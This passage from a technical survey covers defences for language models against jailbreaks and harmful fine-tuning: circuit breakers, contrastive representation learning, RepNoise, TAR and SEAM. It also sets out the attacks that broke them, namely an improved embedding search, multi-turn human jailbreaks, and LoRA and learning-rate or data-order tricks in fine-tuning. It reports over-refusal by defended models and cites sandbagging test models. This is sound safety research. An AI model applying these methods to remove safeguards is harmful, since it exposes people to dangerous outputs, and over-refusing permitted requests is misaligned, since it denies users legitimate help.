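| Embedding attack | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Activation attack | 73.7% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 8.7% |
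| Average, with three other attacks | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

Circuit breakers protected against a much wider range of attacks than R2D2 did. R2D2 did slightly better against GCG, the attack it had trained on, which succeeded on 7.8% of requests. But PAIR succeeded against R2D2 on 59.9% of requests, and the embedding attack on 46.3%. The prefilling results fit the theory particularly well, because in that attack the attacker writes the start of the harmful answer. In one prefilling example, the activations of the circuit-broken Llama-3 moved sharply away from their original direction while the model was still reading the attacker's words.

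Circuit breakers seemed to reduce general ability only slightly. Llama-3's score on MT-Bench, the test of conversational ability, went from 8.05 to 8.00 out of 10, and its average over six tests of knowledge and reasoning went from 68.8% to 68.3%. *AnchorRep* (2026) repeated the MT-Bench test with a different judge. The released Llama-3 model with circuit breakers scored 7.20, well above the original model's 6.44, but a model retrained with the official recipe lost 0.18 points. Because of this gap, which the paper doesn't explain, results for the released model may not hold exactly for the method.

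Refusals of harmless requests were a larger drawback, though how large depends on the requests. On 500 requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, Llama-3's refusals rose from 2.2% to 6.2%. Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, measured a rise from 4% to 38.5% on OR-Bench, which contains harmless requests designed to sound suspicious. In the comments on that work, one of the testers reports that the model refused to help with getting treatment for Covid "without breaking the law". The tester points out that refusing more often is the easiest way to resist attacks, so the improvement in robustness is less impressive than it looks, but still considers the method a major step forward.

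### A stronger search over embeddings

Zou and colleagues described the embedding attack as unrealistically strong. That is reasonable for a closed model but not for an open-weight one.

Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, attacked both released models in this way. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), Schwinn and Geisler made only three modifications to the original embedding attack. The success rate rose from 15.7% to 100% for Mistral and from 9.6% to 100% for Llama-3. The modifications improved the attacker's search and required no additional access. Three models without circuit breakers also reached 100%, so the success rate no longer showed any benefit from the defence. Schwinn and Geisler thank Zou and colleagues for their help, and Zou and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

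A success rate of 100% may overstate how much usable information the attacker gets. In *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, Simko, Sachan and colleagues (2025) ran six configurations of an embedding attack on the released Llama-3 model with circuit breakers and kept the most harmful answer to each of 41 requests. HarmBench's judge counted 90% of these answers as harmful, but only 29% scored above 0.5 on StrongREJECT. Simko and colleagues think that HarmBench's judge relies too much on the opening words, even when the rest is nonsense. This matters more for circuit breakers than for most defences, because they are partly meant to work by breaking off an answer after a compliant opening. The 29% is still three times the 9.6% in the original evaluation of circuit breakers. However, 90% of the original Llama-3's answers scored above 0.5 on StrongREJECT,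 so circuit breakers gave substantial protection against this version of the attack.

Circuit breakers can resist many prompts and still fail against embedding attacks. Harmful requests in real text often produce activations similar to those in the training data, but an embedding attack isn't limited to real text. Each embedding in Llama-3 8B contains 4,096 numbers, so an attacker who adds 20 embeddings can adjust 81,920 numbers.

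Rerouting changes the activations that the training texts produce at two layers of the network. It doesn't delete the knowledge from the weights, and other activations may lead the later layers to the same answer. The original argument holds only if all routes to a harmful answer pass through the activations that training has scrambled. An attacker with gradients can search for a route that avoids them. A low success rate doesn't show whether no such route exists or the search was too weak. Schwinn and Geisler's search succeeded on the same models, which shows that such routes exist.

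Other defences that work on activations have a similar weakness. *Revisiting JBShield* reports that Bailey and colleagues bypassed several of them with attacks designed to produce a harmful answer while making the activations look like those of harmless text.

### Human attackers over several turns

Zou and colleagues limited their claims to single-turn conversations. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, hired experienced testers to attack defended versions of Llama-3 8B over several turns. The testers had only a chat window, with no access to weights or activations. Up to three testers tried each of 240 harmful requests. Each tester had at most 30 minutes per request, and reviewers checked the successes.

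Human attackers succeeded on 51.7% of requests against the rerouted model, while six automated attacks, two of which use gradients, together succeeded on 8.3%. The model that Sheshadri and colleagues had trained with latent adversarial training did worse against humans, who succeeded on 75.4% of requests, although the automated attacks succeeded on only 10.0%. Humans succeeded on 70.4% of requests against Cygnet, a closed model in which Zou and colleagues combined circuit breakers with other methods. In the original paper, every attack on Cygnet except the embedding attack had a success rate of zero.

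The rerouted model was the hardest of the four defended models for people to break, but they still succeeded about half the time, taking an average of 14 minutes per success. The testers had several turns and more than one attempt, and Li and colleagues warn against comparing their results directly with those of the automated attacks, so the results don't show that people are generally better attackers than programs.

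The testers' comments suggest why. Several found that particular words set off the gibberish, even in an innocent question about medicine, and that the rest of the conversation was useless after that. The defence seems to have responded partly to vocabulary, which a person can vary over a long conversation. If so, the activations behind a harmful answer depend more on how the attacker approaches the subject than Zou and colleagues assumed.

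In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences, including circuit breakers, with attacks adapted to each one. They found that none was robust, and their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

### Why fine-tuning is a separate problem

The original evaluation includes no attacks that change the weights, and the training doesn't prepare the model for them. Both losses depend on what the model does with its current weights, so neither measures how quickly harmful fine-tuning would undo the rerouting. The model still has the knowledge behind harmful answers, and an attacker can train it to give them again. Attackers don't need to do this with the released models, because the undefended originals are also public. To protect a new model with circuit breakers, a developer would have to release only the defended version.

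Rerouting may still make some kinds of fine-tuning harder. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) used test models that hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password, and rerouted their activations when the password was absent. The models performed almost normally with the password, so they still had the ability, but fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of it without the password. This is only indirect evidence about misuse, because recovering a hidden skill in a specially built test model differs from getting a chat model to answer harmful requests.

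*Deep Ignorance* (2025) cites a comparison by Che and colleagues in which circuit breaking was the most tamper-resistant method. That ranking may reflect the weakness of the other methods as much as the strength of circuit breakers. *Deep Ignorance* also combines circuit breakers with filtered training data. Hossain and colleagues later ran fine-tuning attacks on circuit-broken models and on a contrastive variant.

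### Contrastive variants

The rerouting loss pushes harmful activations away from their original direction but doesn't specify where they should end up. They could land close to the activations of harmless text, or scatter so that different requests still produce different, detailed answers. Simko and colleagues addressed both possibilities with contrastive representation learning (CRL), which trains a network to place similar inputs close together and dissimilar ones far apart.

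Let h and h′ be the old and new activations on a harmful text, b and b′ the old and new activations on a harmless one, and c the average of the new harmful activations in the batch. With d for distance and m for a margin, the two losses are:

- harmful text: max(0, d(h′, c) − d(h′, h) + m)
- harmless text: max(0, d(b, b′) − d(b′, c) + m)

The harmful loss reaches zero once h′ is closer to the group's centre c than to its old position h by at least the margin m. If m is 4 and h′ is 2 from c and 5 from h, the loss is 1, so training continues. The harmless loss keeps b′ near its old position and away from the harmful group. A further term keeps the model's predictions on harmless text close to the original ones.

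Simko and colleagues also made a version that brings back adversarial training. It inserts a small network at a randomly chosen layer and trains it to make the model produce harmful answers. The resulting activations serve as harmful examples. This helps with models that would otherwise refuse and never enter a harmful state.

The table gives results for Llama-3 8B. REINFORCE-GCG is a stronger variant of GCG, and GSM8K is a test of school mathematics. RepBend, an earlier extension of circuit breaking, uses Euclidean distance instead of cosine similarity and also pulls harmful activations closer together.

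| | REINFORCE-GCG, HarmBench judge | Embedding attack, HarmBench judge | Embedding attack, StrongREJECT above 0.5 | GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.5% | 100% | 90.2% | 75.4% |
| Circuit breakers | 13.8% | 90.2% | 29.3% | 75.4% |
| RepBend | 11.3% | 73.2% | 39.0% | 49.1% |
| CRL | 0.0% | 65.9% | 12.2% | 74.3% |
| CRL with adversarial training | 3.8% | 75.6% | 4.9% | 74.9% |

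CRL improves on circuit breakers against every attack tested and lowers the mathematics score by about a point or less, whereas RepBend lowers it by 26 points. The size of the improvement against embedding attacks depends on the judge. Measured by StrongREJECT, CRL with adversarial training is about six times as hard to break as circuit breakers, but HarmBench's judge still classifies three quarters of its answers as harmful. CRL also did better than circuit breakers on Mistral 7B, but that model remained more vulnerable than Llama-3.

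Whether RepBend or circuit breakers looked stronger also depended on the attack's configuration. By StrongREJECT, one configuration succeeded on 20% of requests against RepBend and 2% against circuit breakers, while another succeeded on 2% against RepBend and 12% against circuit breakers. CRL held up better across all six configurations, but these were variations on the attack that Zou and colleagues had used. An attacker who knows about CRL could instead search for embeddings that produce a harmful answer while keeping the activations away from the harmful group, much as Bailey and colleagues did with other defences. Simko and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not withstand every attack on a model's internal representations.

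## RepNoise and TAR, which train a model to withstand fine-tuning

Two defences from 2024, representation noising (RepNoise) and Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), prepare a model for an attacker who trains it further, which adversarial training on activations and circuit breaking do not. RepNoise is meant to remove from the model's activations whatever harmful fine-tuning would build on. TAR runs fine-tuning attacks on copies of the model during safety training and adjusts the model so that these attacks achieve less.

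### RepNoise: turning harmful activations into noise

*Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the developer can do nothing once the weights are public. The attacker trains the model on harmful questions and answers, and succeeds if its harmfulness rises above a threshold set by the developer. A defence succeeds if it makes the attack take more training steps than the attacker can run, even if further training would eventually break it. The model should also keep its abilities, resist training on harmful examples that the developer never saw, and remain trainable on harmless tasks, since many people download open models to adapt them.

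RepNoise starts from an explanation of why safety training comes off so easily. Fine-tuning often adds only a thin "wrapper" around abilities that stay in the model, a finding by Jain and colleagues that *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes. An attacker then only has to remove the wrapper. RepNoise tries to change what lies underneath, using a loss with three terms:

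L = L_harmless + α·L_noise − β·L_harmful

- L_harmless is the ordinary prediction error on harmless text. Keeping it low preserves the model's abilities.
- L_harmful is the prediction error on harmful answers. Because of the minus sign, training raises it, which is the gradient ascent that some unlearning methods use.
- L_noise measures how far the activations on harmful text are from random noise.

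The constants α and β set the weight of the last two.

RepNoise includes the noise term because raising the prediction error can leave most of the network unchanged. The last layers learn to give harmful words a low probability, but the earlier layers still represent the request in full, so an attacker only needs to retrain the last layers. If the activations follow the same random distribution whatever harmful text the model reads, they carry no information about that text for the later layers to use.

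Suppose one activation has values scattered around 3 for texts about poisons and around −3 for texts about explosives, both in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Later layers can easily tell the two subjects apart. The penalty for each subject is the KL divergence, a common measure of how much two distributions differ, between its values and a standard bell curve, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Here that equals half the square of the mean, so each subject incurs a penalty of 4.5. The penalty falls to zero when both means are 0, and the activation then carries no information about the subject.

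Real networks don't have this scatter, since the same text always produces the same activations. Rosati and colleagues therefore use maximum mean discrepancy, a measure that works from samples, to compare activations on harmful texts against noise at each layer. Matching noise by this measure is a weaker condition than the theory requires, because a set of activations can look random as a whole while each one still depends on its text, much as an encrypted message looks random to anyone without the key.

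### What the first tests of RepNoise found

The main test used the chat version of Llama-2 7B. The team fine-tuned it on 1,000 or 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, a public dataset of harmful questions and answers in 14 categories. They tried each amount of data at three learning rates, which set the size of each update, for a total of six attacks. A classifier then scored the model's answers from 0 to 1 for harmfulness. The table shows the range of scores across the six attacks.

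| | Before the attack | Lowest after an attack | Highest after an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| Extra refusal training | 0.05 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| L_harmful only | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| L_harmless and L_harmful | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.77 |
| RepNoise | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

Additional refusal training gave no protection, and RepNoise without its noise term failed against the stronger attacks. The full method had little effect on performance on other tasks. The MMLU score fell from 46% to 45%, and the defended model learned five harmless writing tasks about as well as the original.

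Rosati and colleagues attribute the result to the depth of the changes RepNoise makes to the model. When they froze the first ten layers during defence training, leaving only later layers to change, the model had no protection and scored 0.72 or 0.73 after the attacks. Freezing layers 20 to 31 made almost no difference. They also trained simple classifiers to tell from the activations whether an input was harmful. These classifiers were less accurate on the RepNoise model than on the original, and harmful fine-tuning did not restore their accuracy. The team concluded that RepNoise removes information about harm. But a simple classifier can miss information that a whole network could use, and detecting a harmful request is a different ability from answering it.

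In one of the team's control experiments, a network with random weights scored between 0.82 and 0.86 after training on the 10,000 harmful examples, because it learned to imitate them. The classifier evidently gives high scores to text that resembles a harmful answer, whether or not the content is useful. Surprisingly, the RepNoise model scored only 0.12 or 0.13 after the same training. Missing knowledge can't explain this, since the random network started with none. Something about the defended weights must have obstructed the training itself, and that obstacle might disappear if the attacker trained the model a little differently.

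Rosati and colleagues found that RepNoise protected against categories of harm they had left out of its training, with scores of at most 0.14, but those examples came from the same dataset. Training on harmful questions gave no protection against an attack that taught the model to write toxic text. An attacker could break the defence even by switching to another collection of harmful questions, or by using higher learning rates, more data or a thorough search for good attack settings. The researchers think a developer is unlikely to have examples much like the attacker's.

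### TAR: attacking the model during training

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, apply adversarial training to the weights. Their objective is:

min over θ of λ_TR · E[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) denotes the weights an attacker gets by fine-tuning a model with weights θ. L_TR, the tamper-resistance loss, is low if the attacked model is still safe. L_retain is low if the unattacked model is still useful, and the λs set the balance between the two losses. This objective averages over a list of attacks the developer has drawn up, whereas Mądry and colleagues' objective for images searches for the worst case.

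Training goes as follows:

1. The developer gives the model an initial safeguard, which need not resist tampering.
2. The algorithm picks an attack from the list and fine-tunes the model for 64 steps, while keeping the original weights.
3. At several points along this attack, it computes L_TR for the attacked model on a fixed batch of text, and adds up the gradients.
4. It computes the gradient of L_retain for the unattacked model on harmless text.
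5. It throws away the attacked weights and updates the original weights with the weighted sum of both gradients. Then it returns to step 2.

To protect against the recovery of dangerous knowledge, the team repeated this loop 750 times, for a total of 48,000 simulated attack steps. Taking several readings from each attack saves a lot of computation, because each intermediate point also serves as a shorter attack. The experiments ran on eight A100 GPUs.

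For dangerous knowledge, the initial safeguard is Random Mapping. It assigns a fixed random vector to each token and trains the model's activations on forbidden text to align with these vectors, while ordinary training on permitted text preserves the rest. Random Mapping is similar to RepNoise and doesn't survive fine-tuning by itself. In biology, it lowered the score on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, to 27.3%, but fine-tuning attacks raised it back to 61.6% on average. TAR without Random Mapping scored almost the same as the full method after the attacks, but scored 47.3% before them. TAR's simulated attacks therefore provide nearly all the tamper resistance, while Random Mapping makes the model safe before any tampering.

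### Approximating the gradient

Step 3 uses a first-order approximation to estimate how a change in the starting weights θ would affect the loss after the attack. The attacked weights are θ′ = θ + Δ(θ), where Δ is the total change that the attack makes. By the chain rule, the exact gradient is the gradient of L_TR at θ′ multiplied by the derivative of θ′ with respect to θ. That derivative depends on how all 64 attack steps would change if the starting weights changed slightly, and calculating it for billions of weights is impractical. TAR therefore treats Δ as a constant, which makes the derivative 1, and applies the gradient measured at the attacked weights to the original ones. The approximation is called first-order because it ignores second derivatives.

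A model with a single weight, θ, illustrates the shortcut. Suppose the attacker minimises ½(θ − 3)² with a step size of 0.5, and the developer wants the attacked weight, θ′, to stay near 0, so L_TR = ½θ′². If θ starts at 1, one attack step moves it to 1 − 0.5 × (1 − 3) = 2. The gradient of L_TR with respect to θ′ is then 2, and TAR uses this value. The exact gradient with respect to the starting θ is 1, because a change in θ changes θ′ by only half as much. TAR's value therefore has the right sign but is twice as large as it should be. If the developer subtracts 0.1 times TAR's value, θ goes from 1 to 0.8, and the same attack then reaches 1.9 instead of 2.

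If the developer continued in this way, θ would end up at −3, from which one attack step leads exactly to 0. A second step would take the attacker to 1.5, and a third to 2.25. In this simple case, the defence only delays the attacker by a fixed number of steps. A language model's loss has a far more complicated shape, so protection could extend well beyond the simulated attack or fall short of it. Tamirisa and colleagues compared simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps and found that longer ones gave longer-lasting protection against a 1,000-step attack.

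### Why knowledge and refusal need different losses

Tamirisa and colleagues tried using the negative of the attacker's loss as L_TR, which trains the model to predict dangerous text badly. The attacker's loss rose sharply during the first few steps of the simulated attack, then quickly fell again. The loss also has no upper limit, so maximising it can make training unstable.

They used entropy instead, which measures how evenly the model spreads its predictions over the possible next tokens. With only four possible tokens, a model that gives each a probability of 25% has the highest possible entropy, about 1.39. If it gives one wrong token 99.7% and the other three 0.1% each, its prediction error is much larger, at 6.9, but its entropy is only about 0.02. Training on the negative of the attacker's loss would therefore push the model towards confident wrong predictions, whereas the entropy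 loss pushes it towards an even spread. With entropy, the attacker's loss eventually stayed high throughout the simulated attack. The case for entropy rests mainly on this experimental result, since the team offers an intuition but no proof.

For refusal, TAR uses a loss from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard way to train on pairs of better and worse answers. High entropy would be the wrong target because a model with maximum entropy produces random tokens instead of a coherent refusal. TAR simulates an attack by training the model on harmful answers, and the DPO loss is low if the attacked model is still more likely to produce a refusal than the harmful answer to the same request.

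The retain loss is the same in both cases. It adds the ordinary prediction error on harmless text to the squared distance between the model's activations and those it had before the simulated attacks began. The squared-distance term resembles the retain loss in circuit breaking.

### TAR's results

The team applied TAR to Llama-3 8B separately for biology, chemistry and computer security. They attacked the biology model in 26 ways and the other two in 24 ways each, varying the data, the batch size, the learning rate, the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into updates), and whether the attack changed all the weights or only LoRA matrices. The attacks ran for 500 steps unless stated otherwise. The table compares TAR with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles activations. Random guessing scores 25% on both tests, and the MMLU scores exclude subjects related to the forbidden one.

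| | Biology | Chemistry | Computer security |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, original model | 70.5% | 47.8% | 46.4% |
| WMDP, RMU after attacks | 64.9% | 46.0% | 42.2% |
| WMDP, TAR before attacks | 28.1% | 28.4% | 23.6% |
| WMDP, TAR after attacks | 35.2% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| MMLU, original model | 67.3% | 68.2% | 68.2% |
| MMLU, TAR before attacks | 54.7% | 56.5% | 60.7% |

Fine-tuning undid almost all of RMU's unlearning, but on average it recovered little of the knowledge that TAR had suppressed. TAR also lowered MMLU scores by an average of 10.6 points in subjects that the developer wanted to keep. Giving the tamper-resistance loss less weight reduces this drop but weakens the protection. At a quarter of the weight, the biology model scored 62.5% on MMLU, but 39.9% on WMDP after the attacks.

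The averages hide some failures. Tamirisa and colleagues report that resistance varied against LoRA and against some learning rates that the simulated attacks had not covered. A two-stage attack also defeated an earlier version of their biology model, which scored 58.7% on WMDP after the attack. Adding a 64-step version of that attack to training lowered the score to 29.7%, even though the test attack ran for 500 steps. They take this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses as they find them. However, attackers can look for new weaknesses after the weights are public, when developers can no longer patch the copies.

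TAR did much less for refusal. After five fine-tuning attacks, the defended Llama-3 answered an average of 63.9% of harmful requests, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. Its score on the conversation test MT-Bench was 6.3, compared with 8.1 for the ordinary model. Under the same attacks, Llama-3 with circuit breakers answered 84.8% of harmful requests, and the RepNoise version of Llama-2 answered 74.5%. Fine-tuning removed nearly all the benefit of every refusal defence in the comparison.

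Where TAR did keep the WMDP score low, the attacked model also did badly on MMLU. Tamirisa and colleagues find this acceptable because the attacker is then responsible for keeping the model useful. However, honest users may also end up with a poor model if forbidden material has slipped into their fine-tuning data. With clean data, the method seems workable. Fine-tuning the biology model on economics texts raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its WMDP score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

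### An independent re-test of both defences

In the first version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues claimed that TAR could resist attacks of up to 5,000 steps, based on tests with 28 attacks. In the abstract of the published version, they claim hundreds of steps. Between the two versions, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), a team from Princeton and Google, re-tested TAR in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Qi had also led the study that undid a model's safety training with ten examples.

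Qi and colleagues attacked the models that the two teams had released, using the kinds of fine-tuning that each paper had already considered and changing only ordinary details.

| What changed | RepNoise | TAR (biology) |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the training examples, over five runs | At two of three learning rates, the worst run was about as harmful as the undefended model | Best run above 60% on WMDP in all three attacks; the original paper had reported roughly 25% for two and 45% for the third |
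| Program that carries out the fine-tuning | Attacks succeeded more consistently, up to the level of the undefended model | Attacks were generally more stable and successful |
| How the learning rate changes over time | Not tested | Largely recovered the WMDP score every time |
| Training on harmless data only | 100 examples largely restored harmful answers | Permitted biology texts largely restored the WMDP score |
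| Format of the test questions, with no fine-tuning | Not tested | First released model rose from about 25% to over 45% |

The order of the examples is the most striking of these, because it doesn't seem like part of an attack. Fine-tuning programs normally shuffle the data, and a different shuffle leads to slightly different weights. The original RepNoise code had shuffling switched off, so the same attack always gave the same result. With shuffling switched on, the published scores for both defences still fell within the range that Qi and colleagues observed. The published scores were real, but each was only one of a wide range of possible results.

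Wide variation between runs favours the attacker, who can repeat an attack and keep the best model. If each run has a 30% chance of success, the defence will usually hold in a single test, but the chance that at least one of five runs succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. The defence still makes the attacker do several runs instead of one, but this adds little difficulty when each run needs little compute. An average over runs would also mislead a developer, who wants to know the worst outcome that an attacker could reach within a given budget.

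### What the defences were doing

Qi and colleagues then looked at why some attacks on TAR had failed. At the start of fine-tuning, the gradients were extremely large and the attacker's loss jumped. They suspect that the resulting updates damaged the model so badly that it could not recover. When they used a learning-rate schedule that kept the first updates small, the jump largely disappeared and the loss fell smoothly towards zero. TAR's resistance may have come largely from making ordinary fine-tuning unstable. This would also explain why the attacked models that scored low on WMDP did badly on MMLU.

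The experiments with harmless data also cast doubt on the claim that these defences remove knowledge. After training on 100 harmless examples, which could not have taught it the answers, the RepNoise model again answered many harmful questions. This conflicts with the original paper, in which Rosati and colleagues reported that RepNoise could mitigate attacks that use harmless data. The two teams used harmless examples that were only partly of the same kind, which may explain some of the difference. The evidence on TAR is a little weaker, because texts on permitted biology may overlap with the material covered by the WMDP questions. But the size of the recovery makes it hard to believe that TAR had removed the model's knowledge of the subject.

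Changing the test format revealed knowledge in the first TAR model without any tampering. The usual WMDP test compares the probabilities that a model gives to the letters A, B, C and D. Qi and colleagues instead put the same questions in Llama-3's normal chat format, let the model answer freely, and had GPT-4o or a person identify its choice. The model then got more than 45% right. It had kept a good part of the knowledge but lost the ability to pick the letter in the usual test's format.

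The second TAR model no longer had this weakness, but it was overly sensitive to harmless biology questions. Qi and colleagues also found a notable loss of ability on a wider range of tasks than the original paper had covered. On other subjects, the TAR model answered some harmful questions that the original Llama-3 would have refused.

### The reply by TAR's developers

Tamirisa and colleagues accepted much of this and added an explanation to the final version of their paper. After the first release, they found that their retain data, which should have contained only permitted material, included a significant amount of forbidden content. TAR had therefore been training the model to keep some of the knowledge it was meant to remove. They cleaned the data and trained new models with the same method and settings. At their request, Qi and colleagues used the new biology model for most of their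 tests.

In their reply, the team also attributes the sensitivity to shuffling to a software fault. A component of the training library had overridden their random seeds, so their test attacks presented the data in orders that the model had already encountered during TAR training. After fixing the fault, the team saw the same variation at 1,000 steps as Qi and colleagues had. They also report that resistance stayed consistent across different orders for 500 steps in nearly all their attacks, and the published results are averages over three seeds.

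This narrower claim is compatible with much of the re-test, in which the attacks on TAR ran for 1,000 steps. LoRA remains an acknowledged weakness, and the correction doesn't settle whether an attack with a more stable learning-rate schedule would succeed within 500 steps. Tamirisa and colleagues also assume only that an attacker won't spend a significant fraction of the model's original training cost, which would allow attacks far longer than 500 steps.

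Qi and colleagues checked their version of the RepNoise code with the original team, as they did for TAR. Their results are consistent with Rosati and colleagues' own warning that the defence is not comprehensive, though it failed at learning rates for which the original paper had reported success.

### How to state a claim about tamper resistance

Qi and colleagues compare a good claim about a defence to the rating of a safe. The American TL-15 rating means that a safe has withstood an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating is useful because it specifies the attacker, the tools and the time, and nobody takes it to mean that the safe is impossible to open. Anyone making a claim about a defended model should likewise state which changes to the weights it covers and how much effort the testers put in. Protection against accidental damage by honest users would be worth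 having even if a determined attacker could get around it, as long as the developer doesn't present it as more than that.

Within the stated limits, they ask for attacks designed for the particular defence, repeated runs with different seeds, several measures of safety, and a broad check on utility. They also warn against averaging over nearly identical attacks. In the first version of the TAR paper, 20 of the 28 biology attacks were variations on fine-tuning with one dataset, and only two used LoRA, which largely broke the defence. If 26 attacks left a model at 25% on WMDP and the two LoRA attacks raised it to 70%, the average would be 28%, barely above guessing, even though any attacker could use LoRA and reach 70%.

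Testing only at the end of an attack can also miss a successful attack, because a model may become harmful and then deteriorate with further training. TamperTest, a testing framework for open-weight models, addresses this by tracking behaviour throughout fine-tuning and combining the results in a single measure of resistance. TAMPERBENCH, by Hossain and colleagues, runs the same attacks on TAR and other defences so that their results can be compared.

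### Later bi-level methods

TAR uses bi-level optimisation, in which one optimisation problem contains another. Several later defences keep this structure, including AntiDote (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, 2025), an adversarial training method for tamper-resistant language models. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) focuses on the simulated attacks. TAR's experiments with different attack lengths give some reason to expect this to help.

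Bi-level training has no natural stopping point, however. The developer must run each simulated step many times, whereas an attacker runs each real step once. TAR used 48,000 simulated steps to achieve consistent resistance to attacks of about 500 steps. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the defence, because the developer trains once and may face many attackers, but only one attacker needs to succeed if they upload the resulting model. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why defences against malicious fine-tuning erode as training continues.

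Training against longer simulated attacks also does not protect a model against other kinds of attack. Tamirisa and colleagues designed TAR only for attackers who fine-tune. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that tamper resistance should cover more than fine-tuning, because someone who runs a model locally can manipulate its prompts or internal representations with far fewer resources.

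## SEAM and other defences that make harmful fine-tuning damage the model

RepNoise and TAR are designed to stop harmful fine-tuning from working. Other defences let it remove the model's refusals but make it ruin the model's other abilities too. The idea goes back to *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson and Mitchell, 2022), which proposed making models that are hard to adapt to harmful tasks but still good at desirable ones. Its algorithm, MLAC, simulates harmful fine-tuning during training, as TAR later did. In a small experiment, MLAC largely kept a BERT-style model (an early and much smaller kind of language model) from learning to identify people's gender, while still letting it learn to classify their professions.

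MLAC searches for weights from which harmful training makes little progress. SEAM, which Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) introduced in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, is instead designed to make the model collapse under harmful fine-tuning.

### Opposed gradients

SEAM uses two gradients at the model's current weights: g_a, the gradient of the prediction error on harmful answers, and g_b, the gradient of the error on ordinary harmless text. An attacker who takes one fine-tuning step on harmful answers with learning rate η changes the weights by −ηg_a. If the step is small, the error on harmless text changes by about −η(g_a·g_b). Harmful training therefore helps the model's other abilities if g_a·g_b is positive and hurts them if it is negative.

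Suppose a model has two weights, with g_a = (2, 0) and g_b = (1, 1), and the attacker uses a learning rate of 0.1. Then g_a·g_b is 2, and the step lowers the error on harmless text by about 0.2. If the developer first moves the weights to a point where g_b is (−1, 1), the same step raises the error by about 0.2. SEAM looks for such points by training the model to minimise the cosine similarity of the two gradients:

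L_sd = (g_a·g_b) / (‖g_a‖ ‖g_b‖)

In the example, this falls from 0.71 to −0.71. At −1, the gradients would point in exactly opposite directions.

The full objective is L = L_ul + α·L_up + β·L_sd. The unlearning loss, L_ul, raises the model's prediction error on harmful answers, so an attacker needs more fine-tuning steps and does more damage to the model. L_up trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Wang and colleagues removed the losses one at a time and found that each mattered. Without L_sd, attacks hardly affected the model's utility, and without L_ul, they did less damage. Without L_up, the defence itself reduced the model's performance to nearly that of random guessing.

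Minimising L_sd is difficult because it already contains gradients, so its own gradient involves second derivatives. The matrix of all second derivatives, called the Hessian, would have about 49 quintillion entries for a model with seven billion weights. SEAM needs only the product of the Hessian H with a known direction v, which it estimates from two ordinary gradients:

Hv ≈ [g(θ + εv) − g(θ)] / ε

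For a single weight with loss θ³, the gradient is 3θ² and the second derivative at θ = 1 is 6. With ε = 0.001, the formula gives 6.003. Wang and colleagues prove that the error shrinks in proportion to ε, but a very small ε causes rounding problems, so they used 0.001. Training with L_sd took about three times as long as training without it.

### SEAM's results

The main tests used the chat version of Llama-2 7B. After applying SEAM, the team fine-tuned the model on 1,000 harmful examples for 250 steps, at five learning rates and with 20 random seeds for each. A classifier scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 100. Utility is the average score on four tests of knowledge and reasoning, where random guessing would score roughly 25%.

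| Learning rate, as a multiple of the lowest | Harmfulness, original model | Harmfulness, SEAM | Utility, original model | Utility, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.0 | 5.0 | 51.6% | 50.8% |
| 1 | 47.3 | 2.6 | 51.7% | 47.9% |
| 2.5 | 77.5 | 3.1 | 50.6% | 42.7% |
| 4 | 80.4 | 5.5 | 49.7% | 39.3% |
| 5 | 78.8 | 0.2 | 49.8% | 25.8% |
| 10 | 79.5 | 0.0 | 50.2% | 26.6% |

After harmful fine-tuning, the SEAM model still refused harmful requests if the learning rate was low, and produced strings of disconnected words if it was high. Harmless fine-tuning still worked. The SEAM model learned to classify film reviews as well as the original (94.4% compared with 94.0%) and was slightly worse at school mathematics (17.3% compared with 18.8%). It also refused fewer safe requests than the original (16% compared with 24%).

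Wang and colleagues tried several attacks designed to counter the defence. They mixed harmful examples into harmless data, added noise to the gradients, and added a term to the attacker's loss to counteract L_sd. They also ran attacks of up to 50,000 steps at low learning rates. Harmfulness stayed below 10 in all of these tests, reaching 9.9 in one of the long attacks.

In the SEAM paper, a model counts as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10 while its utility is above 30%. No attack in the main comparison on Llama-2 met both conditions, but three results elsewhere in the paper do. Llama-3.2 3B reached a harmfulness of 17.5 with a utility of 40.4%, and Llama-3.1 8B reached 12.6 with 35.5%. The third is a Llama-2 model that had trained on only half of the categories of harm. An attack with the other half raised its harmfulness to 11.7 and left its utility almost intact at 49.7%. All three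 are still far less harmful than the undefended models under the same attacks. The defence also reduced utility more on the newer models, lowering that of Llama-3.1 8B from 61.5% to 55.2% before any attack.

The team could not repair a collapsed model. Fifty passes over 10,000 examples, using roughly 50 times as much compute as the attack, left its utility at about 25%. But an attacker has little reason to attempt a repair, because he can download the defended model again and try a gentler attack. A collapse wastes one run, so the defence deters him only if every attack he has the resources to run ends in refusal or collapse.

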